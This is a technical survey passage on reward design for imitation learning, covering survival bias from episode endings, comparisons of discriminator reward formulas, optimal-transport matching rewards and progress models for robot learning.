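The difference matters because of how most reinforcement learning algorithms update their estimates. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate of the current state's value towards the reward plus γ times its estimate for the next state, which is called *bootstrapping*. At a true ending, it leaves out the next-state term because nothing follows. If it also leaves out that term when time runs out, the agent learns that a good state is worth nothing from then on.

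Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that the right way to treat a time limit depends on the task. If the limit is part of the task, running out of time is a true ending, and the agent needs the remaining time as an input. They trained the one-legged robot Hopper with a limit of 300 steps. With the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. Without that input and with no discounting, it learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright.

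If a time limit exists only to make training convenient, the algorithm should keep bootstrapping when time runs out. Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper on episodes of 200 steps, then tested it for up to a million steps. Over 40 training runs with the usual treatment, the longest test lasted 7,238 steps. With continued bootstrapping, the robot hopped for the full million steps, or more than two hours, seven times.

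Confusing time-outs with true endings does more harm when the absorbing state has a learned reward. Suppose every Hopper demonstration runs to the time limit without the expert falling. If the program handles time-outs correctly, the absorbing state appears in no demonstration, and the discriminator gives falling over a low score. If the program marks time-outs as endings, the absorbing state appears in every demonstration, and the discriminator treats falling over as something the expert does. Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm therefore adds the absorbing state only after a true terminal state.

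### Adding a constant to every step

If the rewards are mostly negative and agents keep ending their episodes early, the quickest fix is to add a constant large enough to make most rewards positive. In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) describe doing this in an earlier system of theirs. They train simulated road users to behave like those in drone recordings of traffic, using the AIRL formula. An episode lasts 10 seconds, or 50 steps, but a vehicle's episode ends immediately if it collides or leaves the road. The mostly negative rewards often led vehicles to collide or leave the road, so the earlier system added 5 to the reward at every step.

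Konstantinidis and colleagues write that adding 5 to the reward at each step encourages survival without changing which behaviour is best by the discriminator's measure. That would be true if every episode had the same length. At their discount factor of 0.95, however, the offset adds 9.8 to the return of a vehicle that crashes after two steps and 92.3 to that of one that drives for all 50, so it acts as a survival bonus whose size the designer chooses. It would be neutral only if the absorbing state received it too, in which case every behaviour would gain 5 / (1 − 0.95) = 100.

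A positive offset does little harm in traffic, because real drivers almost never crash and a bonus for staying on the road encourages what the data already shows. It would do serious harm in the corridor, where, with γ = 0.99, an offset of 5 adds 47.8 to the return for walking to the goal and 500 to the return for pacing.

The effect of a fixed offset also depends on how good the discriminator is. If the average reward is −3, adding 5 raises it to 2, so the agent has a reason to keep going. A sharper discriminator might lower the average to −7. The same offset would then raise it only to −2, and the agent would have a reason to end the episode by crashing. When a researcher compares two discriminators using the same offset, the survival bonus can therefore differ between them too.

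To remove this effect, Konstantinidis and colleagues recalculate the offset in every round of training as

offset = target − average reward of the agent's steps in that round

so that the average reward always equals a target chosen in advance. The table compares the fixed offset of 5 with the adaptive one, using the same driving model. The position error is the distance, after 10 seconds, between a simulated road user and the real one. The collision rates leave out pedestrians and cyclists.

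| Training data → test data | Collisions, fixed | Collisions, adaptive | Position error, fixed | Position error, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION → same | 1.38% | 0.70% | 8.51 m | 9.05 m |
| DeepScenario → same | 1.09% | 0.67% | 7.86 m | 7.79 m |
| DeepScenario → INTERACTION | 5.54% | 3.24% | 16.05 m | 14.44 m |

Collisions fell in all three comparisons. On the first dataset the vehicles also strayed 0.54 metres further from the real vehicles' positions, as one would expect from a larger reward for staying alive. That increase is not much bigger than the spread between the seven training runs, though, so it may be partly chance.

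The comparison changes both whether the offset adapts and how large the average reward is. The adaptive version's targets were 33 for INTERACTION and 9 for DeepScenario, while adding a fixed offset of 5 to a negative average gives less than 5. The adaptive version therefore rewarded survival much more, and that alone could have reduced collisions. The team's own tests of targets from 1 to 39 are consistent with this. Higher targets made driving safer, with the biggest gains at the low end, but past a certain point the position error began to rise.

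Someone still has to choose the target. Konstantinidis and colleagues chose theirs based on collisions and position errors on held-out traffic, which is reasonable for a driving simulator because everyone agrees that crashing is bad. But part of the driving behaviour then comes from the target rather than the recordings.

### Methods without a separate reward model

Some imitation methods have no discriminator or reward formula, but they can still have the problem because they need a value for what comes after the end of an episode, usually zero.

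*Soft Q imitation learning* (SQIL), proposed by Reddy and colleagues, gives a reward of 1 to every step in the demonstrations and 0 to every step the agent takes. Each training batch contains equal numbers of the two kinds of step. A step that both the demonstrator and the agent take therefore gets an average reward between 0 and 1. When the values are stored in a simple table, that average is ρᴱ/(ρᴱ + ρ), the output of a perfect discriminator. SQIL therefore behaves roughly as if its reward were D itself, which is never negative.

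In theory this should create a survival bias. Suppose an agent in the corridor paces between cells 10 and 11. Half its steps go from 10 to 11, compared with a tenth of the demonstrator's, so that step has an average reward of 1/6. Continuing to pace from cell 11 is then worth about 8.3, while stepping into the goal is worth at most 1.

Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that their method, SQIL, assumes a reward of zero after an episode ends, but argue that this does little harm. Their tests included walking robots, which should avoid ending the episode, and Lunar Lander, where a successful landing ends it. On Lunar Lander, SQIL succeeded in 88% of episodes and the expert in 89%. This is a counterexample to the prediction from the corridor, but a limited one, because the 88% comes from the best run of 100 consecutive episodes during training. They also advise stopping once the training error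 settles, so the figure would not show a bias that grew later.

*IQ-Learn* also does without a discriminator. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, train a single set of Q-values from the demonstrations. The policy follows directly from them, because the agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q). So does a reward, which anyone can recover afterwards as

r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

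where V(s′) is the value of the next state. On Hopper, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. With a single demonstration, the method matched the expert on Hopper and came close on four other simulated robots.

The weak point is V(s′) when s′ ends the episode. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) notes that IQ-Learn sets this value to zero, which brings back the old default. It also shows that the version of IQ-Learn that people use for robots amounts to fitting Q-values to two fixed rewards, a positive one for the demonstrator's steps and a negative one for the agent's.

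In one of their experiments these rewards were 2 and −2, with γ = 0.99. An agent that behaves nothing like the demonstrator and never stops gets a discounted return of −2 / (1 − 0.99) = −200. If it falls over, the falling step is worth only −2, so an agent that is doing badly loses less reward by falling than by continuing.

The correction sets the value of the final state to r / (1 − γ), the total discounted reward for staying there forever. The reward r is 2 if the state comes from a demonstration and −2 if it comes from the agent. With γ = 0.99, a fall by the agent is now worth −200, the lowest possible value.

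Al-Hafez and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid, and the agent learned to walk with the repair. Without it, the steps that ended an episode had average values between −2 and −6, and some training runs failed. In the failed runs, the agent's ordinary steps had values close to or lower than those of falling over, so it had little reason to stay up. The repair also worked in a small task where a point had to reach the middle of a square without entering an area that ended the episode. Under the original treatment, the point reached the middle only some of the time.

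This repair handles the corridor's two exits better than a shared absorbing state does, because it attaches the value to the step that ends the episode. The step into the pit occurs only in the agent's data, so its value goes to −200. The step into the goal also occurs in the demonstrations, so its value settles between −200 and 200, reaching zero once the agent takes that step as often as the demonstrator does. The program must still distinguish real endings from time limits. If it treats running out of time as a real ending, a humanoid that walks perfectly until the time limit gets −200 for its last step.

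## Choosing a reward formula: what the comparisons found

You can tell from the sign of a reward formula which way it biases an agent, but not how much that bias matters compared with the other differences between imitation programs. Several teams have tested this by training agents on the same tasks with different formulas. Their rankings of the formulas conflict, mostly because the episodes in their experiments end for different reasons.

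### Half a million agents

Orsini and colleagues ran by far the largest comparison, training more than 500,000 agents. They wrote one program that could reproduce most adversarial imitation methods with different settings. The more than 50 settings included the reward formula, the learning algorithm, the size of the networks, and whether the end of an episode led to an absorbing state with a learned reward. The program drew every setting at random for each agent, so no formula had the advantage of other settings tuned to suit it.

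The agents learned ten tasks. In five of them a simulated robot had to walk or run, and in the other five a robot hand had to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. People supplied the demonstrations for one door task and one hammer task, and trained agents supplied them for the other eight. Each agent learned from 11 demonstrations but saw only every twentieth step of each.

Orsini and colleagues tested each agent ten times during training and averaged the results, so agents that learned quickly scored higher. For each formula, they reported the score that only 5% of its agents exceeded. A designer who tried 13 random combinations of settings would have about an even chance of finding one that did that well.

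In the first round, the researchers trained about 120,000 agents using all four common formulas. FAIRL did much worse than the rest, probably because its exponential term can produce enormous negative rewards. Capping the rewards helped it a lot. The researchers then dropped FAIRL and trained another 250,000 agents with the other three formulas and narrower ranges for the remaining settings.

In five of the tasks, an episode ends early if the robot falls or the hand drops the pen, so better behaviour makes episodes longer. Without the absorbing state, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas on these tasks, and log D was often the worst. With the absorbing state, the lead of −log(1 − D) disappeared, which suggests that it came from favouring longer episodes rather than from teaching imitation better.

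Once the endings were corrected, the AIRL formula did best on every task with machine-made demonstrations. The log D formula was only slightly behind, while −log(1 − D) did noticeably worse on the humanoid and the pen.

Rescaling the agent's observations often mattered more than the choice of formula, and the discount factor was among the most important settings. A designer who gets poor results from a recommended formula should probably check those two before switching formulas.

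### Demonstrations from people

With human demonstrations, −log(1 − D) performed better than the AIRL formula. Survival bias can't explain the difference, because the agent's episodes in the door and hammer tasks always last 200 steps.

Orsini and colleagues suspect that the cause is a mismatch in length between the demonstrations and the agent's episodes. The human demonstrators decided when they had finished, so their recordings vary in length and some run past 200 steps. The agent can't stop early or keep going, so it may be unable to match the recordings however well it learns. The divergence behind the AIRL formula puts no limit on the penalty for going where the demonstrators never went, unlike the one behind −log(1 − D).

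A step with D = 0.001 receives a reward of −6.9 under the AIRL formula and almost zero under −log(1 − D). If an agent can't avoid all such steps, the AIRL formula can make it match the demonstrations much less closely elsewhere in order to take slightly fewer of them.

The scoring method may also have contributed. The researchers scored agents on each task's own reward, scaled so that random behaviour got 0 and the demonstrators got 1. In the hammering task, the best agent trained on human demonstrations finished with a score of 5.55, compared with 1.45 for the best one trained on machine-generated demonstrations. Some of the people had probably failed to drive in the nail. In the door task, the reward is highest when the door is fully open, and people didn't always open it fully. A formula could therefore score well on human data partly because its agents copied the demonstrations less faithfully.

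Two tasks with one robot hand are limited evidence for a rule. Orsini and colleagues' broader warning, that a method tuned on machine-made demonstrations may do poorly on recordings of people, has stronger support. Human demonstrations also worked better with smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and more protection against overfitting.

### Where the neutral formula failed

A smaller comparison from the same year gave a different result for the AIRL formula. In *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, Yawei Wang and Xiu Li tested eight formulas on six simulated robots. They trained each agent with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, using five demonstrations from a trained agent, and they describe no correction for the end of an episode. The table shows the average score over five runs for seven of the formulas, on a scale where the expert scores 1.

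| Formula | HalfCheetah | Reacher | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| D | 1.10 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| D² | 1.10 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.94 |
| e to the power D | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.70 |
| AIRL | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| log D | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
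| −1/D | 1.09 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The choice of formula made almost no difference in the first two tasks, where every episode has the same length. In the other four, where a fall ends the episode, the formulas that can give negative rewards mostly failed. Wang and Li conclude that −log(1 − D) is good enough for typical robot tasks, that the supposedly unbiased AIRL formula suits only some of them, and that survival bias may be less widespread than people think.

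The first two conclusions are fair summaries of the table, but the third doesn't follow from it. In Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, staying up is most of what the agent has to learn, so survival bias looks like success. The results for e to the power D suggest that the bias is there. That formula gives a reward of at least 1 per step however badly the agent imitates, and at most 1.72 more for imitating perfectly. An agent that tries to run therefore risks losing a lot of reward by falling, and three of the four robots that can fall did much worse with e to the power D than with D.

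The results on BipedalWalker give Wang and Li some support. Reaching the far end of the course also ends the episode in this task, so an agent with a positive reward could collect more of it by taking longer to get there. Agents trained on the positive reward −log(1 − D) still walked almost as well as the expert.

The ranking was nearly reversed in Jena and colleagues' grid worlds, where finishing the task ends the episode. Agents trained on −log(1 − D) always ran to the time limit. In GoToDoor, agents trained on log D had shorter episodes than those trained on the AIRL formula but succeeded less often, as would be expected if some of them hurried through the wrong door. A researcher who tested only on Hopper would discard the formulas that work best in the grid worlds.

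The AIRL formula did very well for Orsini and colleagues but very badly for Wang and Li. The purpose of the benchmark explains less of this difference, since both used Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. The absorbing state is probably the main reason, and the learning algorithm may be another. On BipedalWalker, the AIRL formula failed with PPO but worked very well with TD3, an algorithm that reuses old experience. Orsini and colleagues had dropped PPO before their main experiment. They also searched over many settings, while Wang and Li used one fixed set, so the first study measures how well a formula can do with tuning and the second measures how it does without it.

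Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) had the same problem in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* when they followed the advice to use a neutral formula and put the AIRL formula into GAIL to avoid reward bias. They left out the absorbing state because earlier results suggested that it mattered mainly for tasks with a goal. On their version of Hopper, GAIL scored 13, compared with 1,078 for the demonstrations and 1,006 for behavioural cloning. The formula can't be the whole explanation, since an agent with the same formula and a differently built discriminator scored 445. But the combination of a neutral formula, uncorrected episode endings and a robot that can fall has done badly in two independent studies.

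### What robot builders use

People who train walking robots have largely settled on rewards that never go negative. *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025), for example, uses a common formula for legged robots that keeps the imitation reward between 0 and 1.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PDM*, explain the choice. They trained a 42-kilogram humanoid to walk, climb boxes and do a flip, using the discriminator's logit h as the starting point for the reward. The logit can drop sharply during training, and negative rewards can shorten episodes, so they used

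reward = 0.25 × (h + 2), with any h below −2 counted as −2

This is a quarter of the AIRL reward plus 0.5 per step, with negative values set to zero, so it is a survival bonus like the constant added in the driving simulator. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues also tried −log(1 − D) and found only small differences, which suggests that the exact shape matters little once the reward can't go negative.

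The bonus suits a robot that has to stay upright. Most of these robots also receive a task reward, such as one for following a commanded speed, so standing still earns less than doing the task. Without a task reward, there is less to keep the robot from standing still.

### A language model looks for a better formula

A reward formula doesn't have to be derived from a divergence, as the common ones were. Chirra and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, write new formulas, starting from the four common ones. In each of ten rounds, a program picked 20 random pairs of formulas, showed the model each pair's code and scores, and asked for a new formula that combined the pair's strengths. The program then trained 16 agents with each new formula on a miniature version of the game Space Invaders, scored the formula by how far the agents' behaviour was from the demonstrations, and kept the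 ten best formulas. The search covered 200 candidates and took three hours.

The winner, which they call DAIL, is

reward = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1)

where x is the logit. Since sigmoid(x) is D, some algebra turns this into D³ / (D² + (1 − D)²), which always lies between 0 and 1. It gives 0.001 at D = 0.1, 0.25 at D = 0.5 and 0.89 at D = 0.9.

A step with D = 0.1 thus earns only 0.5% as much as a step with D = 0.5, compared with 15% under −log(1 − D). Chirra and colleagues think the formula works because near-random behaviour earns almost nothing, which makes the reward less noisy. To support this, they tested each of the formula's two factors separately on Space Invaders. Both factors also stay between 0 and 1 but give more reward to near-random steps, and both did worse than the full formula.

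On Space Invaders, agents trained with the new formula scored 12.5% higher than agents trained with −log(1 − D), and their behaviour was 20% closer to the demonstrations. The new formula also scored higher on two games the search hadn't used, with 0.66 against 0.52 on Asterix and 1.01 against 0.85 on Breakout, where 1 is the expert's score. On simulated robots with fixed-length episodes, its average score was higher than those of the common formulas, though its median was slightly below the AIRL formula's.

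The advantage depends on the *regulariser*, a technique that keeps the discriminator from fitting its training data too closely. The table shows average scores over the three games.

| Regulariser | DAIL | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty (used in the search) | 0.85 | 0.73 |

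DAIL does best in three of the five rows. When each formula uses its best regulariser, DAIL leads 0.96 to 0.85, a smaller gap than with spectral normalisation.

### What the search leaves unsettled

Chirra and colleagues used games that end when the player loses, so an agent does well by staying alive. AIRL and log D did poorly on these games. The researchers also tried three formulas derived from other divergences. Like those two, these formulas can give negative rewards, and all three scored about zero on Asterix and Breakout. One of them, based on the squared Hellinger distance, scored between 0.82 and 1.49 on the five robot tasks with fixed-length episodes, so it can teach imitation when the agent can't end the episode.

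A search on such a game will favour formulas that never go negative, whatever their other merits. Chirra and colleagues ran the search twice on Space Invaders and once on Breakout, and list the top five formulas from each run. Of these 15 formulas, 13 are never negative, and the other two never fall below −0.04. They also report that fixing the length of the games made performance significantly worse, which may mean that the agents were learning part of the task from the endings.

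The results on fixed-length robot tasks show that the formula's advantage over −log(1 − D) doesn't come only from its sign, which has no effect on those tasks. But the researchers report no test on a task that ends in success, and calculations for such a task are discouraging. In Kostrikov and colleagues' three-state example, with γ = 0.99 and a perfect discriminator, the new formula gives 1.01 for going round the loop once before finishing and 0.78 for going straight to the goal. From the second state, looping forever is worth about 12, while the step into the goal can never earn more than 1, so more training of the discriminator can't remove the incentive to loop.

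It is also unclear how much of the formula is new. At the three values of D above, D² gives 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, all close to DAIL's values. Wang and Li had already found that D² works about as well as −log(1 − D) on robots that can fall. Testing D² on the same games would show whether the language model found something better than D² or rediscovered a simple formula.

### Which formula to start with

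The table gives a starting point for each combination of episode type, demonstrations and access to the environment. "Correct the ending" means using a fixed episode length or adding an absorbing state with a learned reward. If episodes can end in either success or failure, the absorbing state should record which happened.

| What can end an episode early | Can the designer change the environment? | Machine-made demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
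|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No need | AIRL | −log(1 − D) |
| Only failure | Yes | Correct the ending, then AIRL | Correct the ending, then −log(1 − D) |
| Only failure | No | −log(1 − D) | −log(1 − D) |
| Only success | Yes | Correct the ending, then AIRL | Correct the ending, then −log(1 − D) |
| Only success | No | log D | log D |
| Success or failure | Yes | Correct the ending, then AIRL | Correct the ending, then −log(1 − D) |
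| Success or failure | No | AIRL, for short tasks only | AIRL, for short tasks only |

The recommendations for human demonstrations have weaker evidence than those in the other column. The recommendations to use −log(1 − D) after a correction are extrapolated from two tasks with a robot hand. Where the designer can't change the environment, the recommendations are based only on the sign of the reward.

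When only failure can end an episode and the designer can't correct the ending, −log(1 − D) works partly because its bias favors the behavior the task requires. That bias is acceptable when the goal is to keep a robot on its feet, but not when measuring how well a method imitates.

None of these comparisons supports any formula for long tasks that can end in success or failure when the designer can't change the environment. The corridor becomes such a task if the goal is far enough away, and so does almost any job for a real robot that can break something.

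## Rewards for resembling a recording or making progress

A designer who doesn't want to train a discriminator can reward the agent by comparing it directly with a recorded demonstration. Some of these rewards depend on how closely the agent's states resemble the demonstrated ones, and others on how much of the task the agent seems to have completed. The designer can often set the reward before training starts, so it doesn't change as the agent improves. But the agent can still earn more by stalling near the goal than by reaching it.

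### Matching steps to a demonstration

The simplest reward for resembling a recording grows as the agent gets closer to any demonstrated state. The agent can then find one state it matches well and stay there. *Dejavu* (2025), which rewards robots for resembling recordings of past attempts, describes its agents "vibrating in place" near a matching pose. To fix this, it adds separate terms for progress, movement, idling and time.

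In *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020) instead let the agent use each part of a demonstration only once. Their method, PWIL, comes from *optimal transport*, the study of how to turn one distribution into another with the least work, usually pictured as moving piles of earth into holes. Each of the agent's T steps is a pile of size 1/T, and each of the D demonstrated steps is a hole of size 1/D. The work is the amount of earth moved times the distance, and the lowest possible total is the *Wasserstein distance*.

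Finding the cheapest plan requires knowing the whole episode, but the agent needs a reward at every step. PWIL therefore matches each step as it happens:

1. When an episode starts, the program gives every demonstrated step an unused weight of 1/D.
2. The agent takes a step, which has a weight of 1/T.
3. The program finds the closest demonstrated step with unused weight and assigns as much of the agent's step to it as fits. The cost is the assigned weight times the distance.
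4. If some of the agent's step is left over, the program assigns it to the next closest demonstrated step, and so on, adding up the costs.
5. The agent receives a reward of 5 × exp(−k × cost), where k is a positive scaling constant.

If T and D are equal, every step the agent takes uses up one demonstrated step. The matching doesn't always minimize the total cost. In one of Dadashi and colleagues' illustrations, its cost is 7 and the lowest possible is 5, because an earlier step uses up a demonstrated state that would have matched a later step better. The reward also depends on the episode's history, as the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so the same step can receive a lower reward the second time.

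PWIL trained a simulated humanoid to run using a single demonstration, with an average score above 7,000. Other researchers had counted the task as solved at 5,000, which a robot can reach by standing, so a preference for staying upright can't explain the whole result. When Dadashi and colleagues let the agent match the same demonstrated steps repeatedly, performance dropped significantly on three of the six simulated robots. It also dropped on five of the six when they stopped rescaling each measurement by how much it varied in the demonstrations, so performance depends heavily on the choice of distance.

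PWIL's reward is always positive, so it can create a survival bias. Suppose the corridor agent can also stand still, episodes last up to 200 steps, and the distance depends only on the cell. Each agent step then has a weight of 1/200 and each demonstrated step a weight of 1/10, so the agent can spend 20 steps in every cell and still match the demonstration perfectly. At a reward of 5 per step, this earns 1,000 before discounting, compared with 50 for walking straight to the goal.

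Dadashi and colleagues dealt with this in a task where a robot hand had to open a door. Opening the door ended the episode, but they treated the end as an absorbing state, so much of the weight in demonstrations that finished early fell on that state. The agent consistently learned to open the door from 25 human demonstrations that it saw only as images. In the corridor, if the demonstration had 190 more steps at the goal, the agent could match it perfectly for only one step in each earlier cell.

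### When the order is missing

Optimal transport compares the states the agent and the demonstrator visit but ignores when they visit them. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, give an example in which the demonstrator moves clockwise around a small grid. An agent that goes the other way visits the same places and earns the same reward. This matters less for a walking robot whose recorded state includes its velocity, since walking backwards then looks different, than for a robot that has to assemble parts in a fixed order from a video demonstration.

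*Dynamic time warping* restores the order by requiring the matches to move forward through the demonstration. But any number of the agent's frames can match the same demonstrated frame, so an agent can stall at the second subgoal until the last few frames of the episode and earn as much as one that completes every subgoal.

*TemporalOT* matches each of the agent's frames only to demonstrated frames from about the same time. This works if the agent and the demonstrator move at the same pace. If the video speeds through part of the task, a slow agent that never reaches the later subgoals can get a higher reward than one that finishes.

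Huey and colleagues propose a reward called ORCA, which measures how well the agent has covered all the demonstrated frames in order. At each step, the program scores how well the agent's current frame matches each demonstrated frame, from near 0 for a poor match to 1 for a perfect one. Coverage of the first demonstrated frame is the agent's best match to it so far. Coverage up to any later frame is the larger of two numbers: its value one step earlier, and the coverage up to the preceding demonstrated frame multiplied by the agent's current match to this one.

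Suppose a video has three frames, and the agent matches the first and third perfectly but its match to the second never exceeds 0.1. Its coverage of the video can't exceed 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so it loses most of the reward by skipping the middle frame. The reward at each step is the coverage of all the frames before the last, multiplied by how well the agent currently matches the last frame, so the agent has to stay at the last frame to keep receiving reward.

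Huey and colleagues tested this on ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. They kept the first fifth of each demonstration at its original speed and sped up the rest by five to ten times. The score is the number of steps on which the agent succeeded, divided by the number on which the expert did.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| ORCA | 0.50 |
| Counting subgoals within a fixed distance | 0.16 |
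| TemporalOT | 0.11 |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0.01 |

ORCA's reported improvement is 4.5-fold over TemporalOT but about threefold over the cruder method of counting subgoals. ORCA also scored 0.04 or less on three of the ten tasks.

The ORCA agents in the table spent the first half of training on TemporalOT's reward. When the demonstrations were well timed, this raised the average score from 0.33 with ORCA alone to 0.57. In one task, the robot had to pick up a stick and push a bottle with it. Agents trained only on ORCA pushed the bottle without the stick, because starting close to the stick already gave them partial credit for the frames they skipped. On four tasks where a humanoid had to stand and hold its arms in a given position, the early training lowered the average return from 62.9 with ORCA alone to 43.3. Agents trained only on TemporalOT averaged 6.55.

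ORCA keeps rewarding the agent for as long as it stays at the final frame, which suits tasks that continue after success. If success ended the episode, an agent that had covered the earlier frames and matched the last one at 0.9 could receive 0.9 per step by waiting, but only a single reward of 1 by finishing.

### Time as a label for progress

A progress model estimates how much of a task is done, usually as a number from 0 to 1. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) explains that this is harder than recognising success, because the model has to identify which evidence matters and how it relates to progress.

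Labelling every frame by hand would take too long, so researchers often base the labels on time. If a successful demonstration has T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, and a neural network learns to predict that label from the images and a description of the task. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) uses this rule for its successful recordings.

The rule counts every frame as equal progress toward completing the task. If a demonstrator pauses for 20 frames out of 100, the label rises by 0.2 while nothing happens. If they drop an object and pick it up again, the label rises during both the drop and the retry. The same halfway point can also get different labels when two people reach it at different speeds. If the camera keeps running after the task is done, frames showing the finished task get labels below 1. To reduce this error, Liang and colleagues checked ten recordings from each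 data source to see where the task ended.

Failed attempts have no such label, because their last frame doesn't show a completed task. An agent in training mostly fails, so a model trained only on successes has to judge behaviour unlike anything it has seen. Some researchers play parts of successful videos backwards and give them falling progress labels. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) object in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* that reversed videos can be physically implausible and don't necessarily show how real mistakes unfold.

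They made a dataset of 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles, with labels for the stages of each task and for the frames that contain errors. Each stage accounts for a fixed share of progress, however long it takes. During an error, the progress label falls, at most as fast as it had been rising, and then climbs again. 263 recordings contain a labelled mistake, but all of them end in success, so a model can learn about recovery from them but not about attempts that never succeed.

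The usual test of a progress model has a similar gap. It measures how closely the predictions follow the order of the frames. Wang and colleagues note that it can therefore penalise a model for correctly predicting a setback.

### Paying for the level or for the change

Even a perfect progress model can produce a bad reward. Suppose the corridor agent can stand still, has a limit of 200 steps, and gains 0.1 of progress with each step towards the goal. The designer can set the reward at each step to the agent's current progress or to the change in progress since the previous step. The table gives the undiscounted totals.

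| Behaviour | Paid for the level | Paid for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal in ten steps | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Stop at 0.9 and wait until step 200 | 176.4 | 0.9 |

If the reward at each step is the level of progress, an agent that walks to the goal earns 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0 = 5.5. An agent that stops at 0.9 earns 4.5 over its first nine steps and then 0.9 on each of the remaining 191. If the reward is instead the change in progress, the total is the progress at the end minus the progress at the start, so waiting adds nothing.

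*Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb, rewards changes in progress and gives each completion bonus once. The new bulb stays in its socket once installed, so giving a bonus for it at every step would reward the robot for letting time run out instead of finishing the task.

If the agent discounts later rewards, rewarding the plain change in a score has the same flaw as a shaping term that leaves out γ. Over an endless episode, the agent still receives (1 − γ) times the reward it would get for the level of the score, or one percent of it at γ = 0.99. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this kind of distortion a "semantic trap".

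That can matter when the agent has to undo earlier work. Suppose a robot with progress of 0.9 can finish only by starting over, which drops its progress to 0 and then raises it to 1 after 20 steps. It loses 0.9 now and gains 1 × 0.99²⁰ = 0.82 later, so without a task reward it gets a higher return by waiting.

The potential-based form γp′ − p, where p and p′ are the progress before and after a step, removes this preference. Standing still at 0.9 now gives a reward of −0.009 per step, for a discounted sum of −0.9 over an endless wait. Starting over also gives −0.9, provided the final state has a potential of zero, so the choice between them depends only on the task reward. Tan and colleagues use a policy-invariant reward of this kind. With a progress model adapted to the task from one demonstration, their robot's success rate rose from almost zero to 95% in about 150 attempts.

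*Event2Reward* (2026) adds the same form, multiplied by a weight, to the task reward. It also stresses that predicted progress should fall when the robot undoes what it has achieved. Otherwise the robot may get a positive reward for an action that sets it back, which would misguide its learning.

### How progress models judge failed attempts

Recent robot reward models learn from failures as well as successes. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on more than a million recordings. The successful recordings have time labels. Failed recordings without labels are used only in comparisons, from which the model learns that a successful attempt is better than a failed one.

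They then tested it on recordings from three institutions that it hadn't trained on. The first column of numbers below shows how well predicted progress followed time in successful videos. The second shows how well the final predictions ranked failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at the same task. Both scales run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Agreement with time | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
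| Time labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Time labels and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The ranking score doubled, while the agreement with time hardly changed. A model can therefore look excellent on successful videos and still evaluate failures poorly. RoboReward, an earlier model and the strongest competitor in this test, scored 0.50 on the ranking.

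Liang and colleagues also used Robometer to train a real robot arm. The arm's success rate rose from 20% to 85% in under 45 minutes, compared with 55% when trained with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot moved the wrong object. Because the reward model also determined when an attempt had succeeded, these mistakes ended the attempt early and reinforced the wrong behaviour.

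Robometer did less well on cloth. When it was tested on detecting failures in 100 robot attempts, its average F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms, was 0.81, but its score on folding a towel was 0.58. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness when it compared progress models on one successful and one failed attempt to fold a cloth. Each attempt earned a point whenever its estimated progress passed its previous maximum. The failed attempt earned 88% as many points as the successful one with Robometer's estimates, 84% with Robo-Dopamine's, and 97% with those of GVL, which prompts a general vision-language model to estimate progress.

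The failed attempt collected 50% with RARM, the paper's model. RARM compares short clips of the agent's behaviour with clips from one successful demonstration and ignores any match below a confidence threshold. Without the threshold, the failed attempt received 1.89 times as much reward as the successful one. The comparison covers only one pair of attempts, and the points follow RARM's reward rule, not the rewards the other models normally give.

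Training with RARM gave the best overall success rate on nine simulated tasks, and a version that rewarded similarity itself did worse. After 30 practice attempts with RARM, a real two-armed robot completed 14 of 30 hand-overs, compared with 5 when it was rewarded only for success.

RARM's rule prevents the agent from being rewarded twice for the same progress, but it gives one point for any advance, however large. An agent that passes through all 100 clips of a demonstration receives 100 points, while one that moves twice as fast and matches every second clip receives 50. The rule therefore slightly favours slow progress, although discounting and the separate reward for success work against this.

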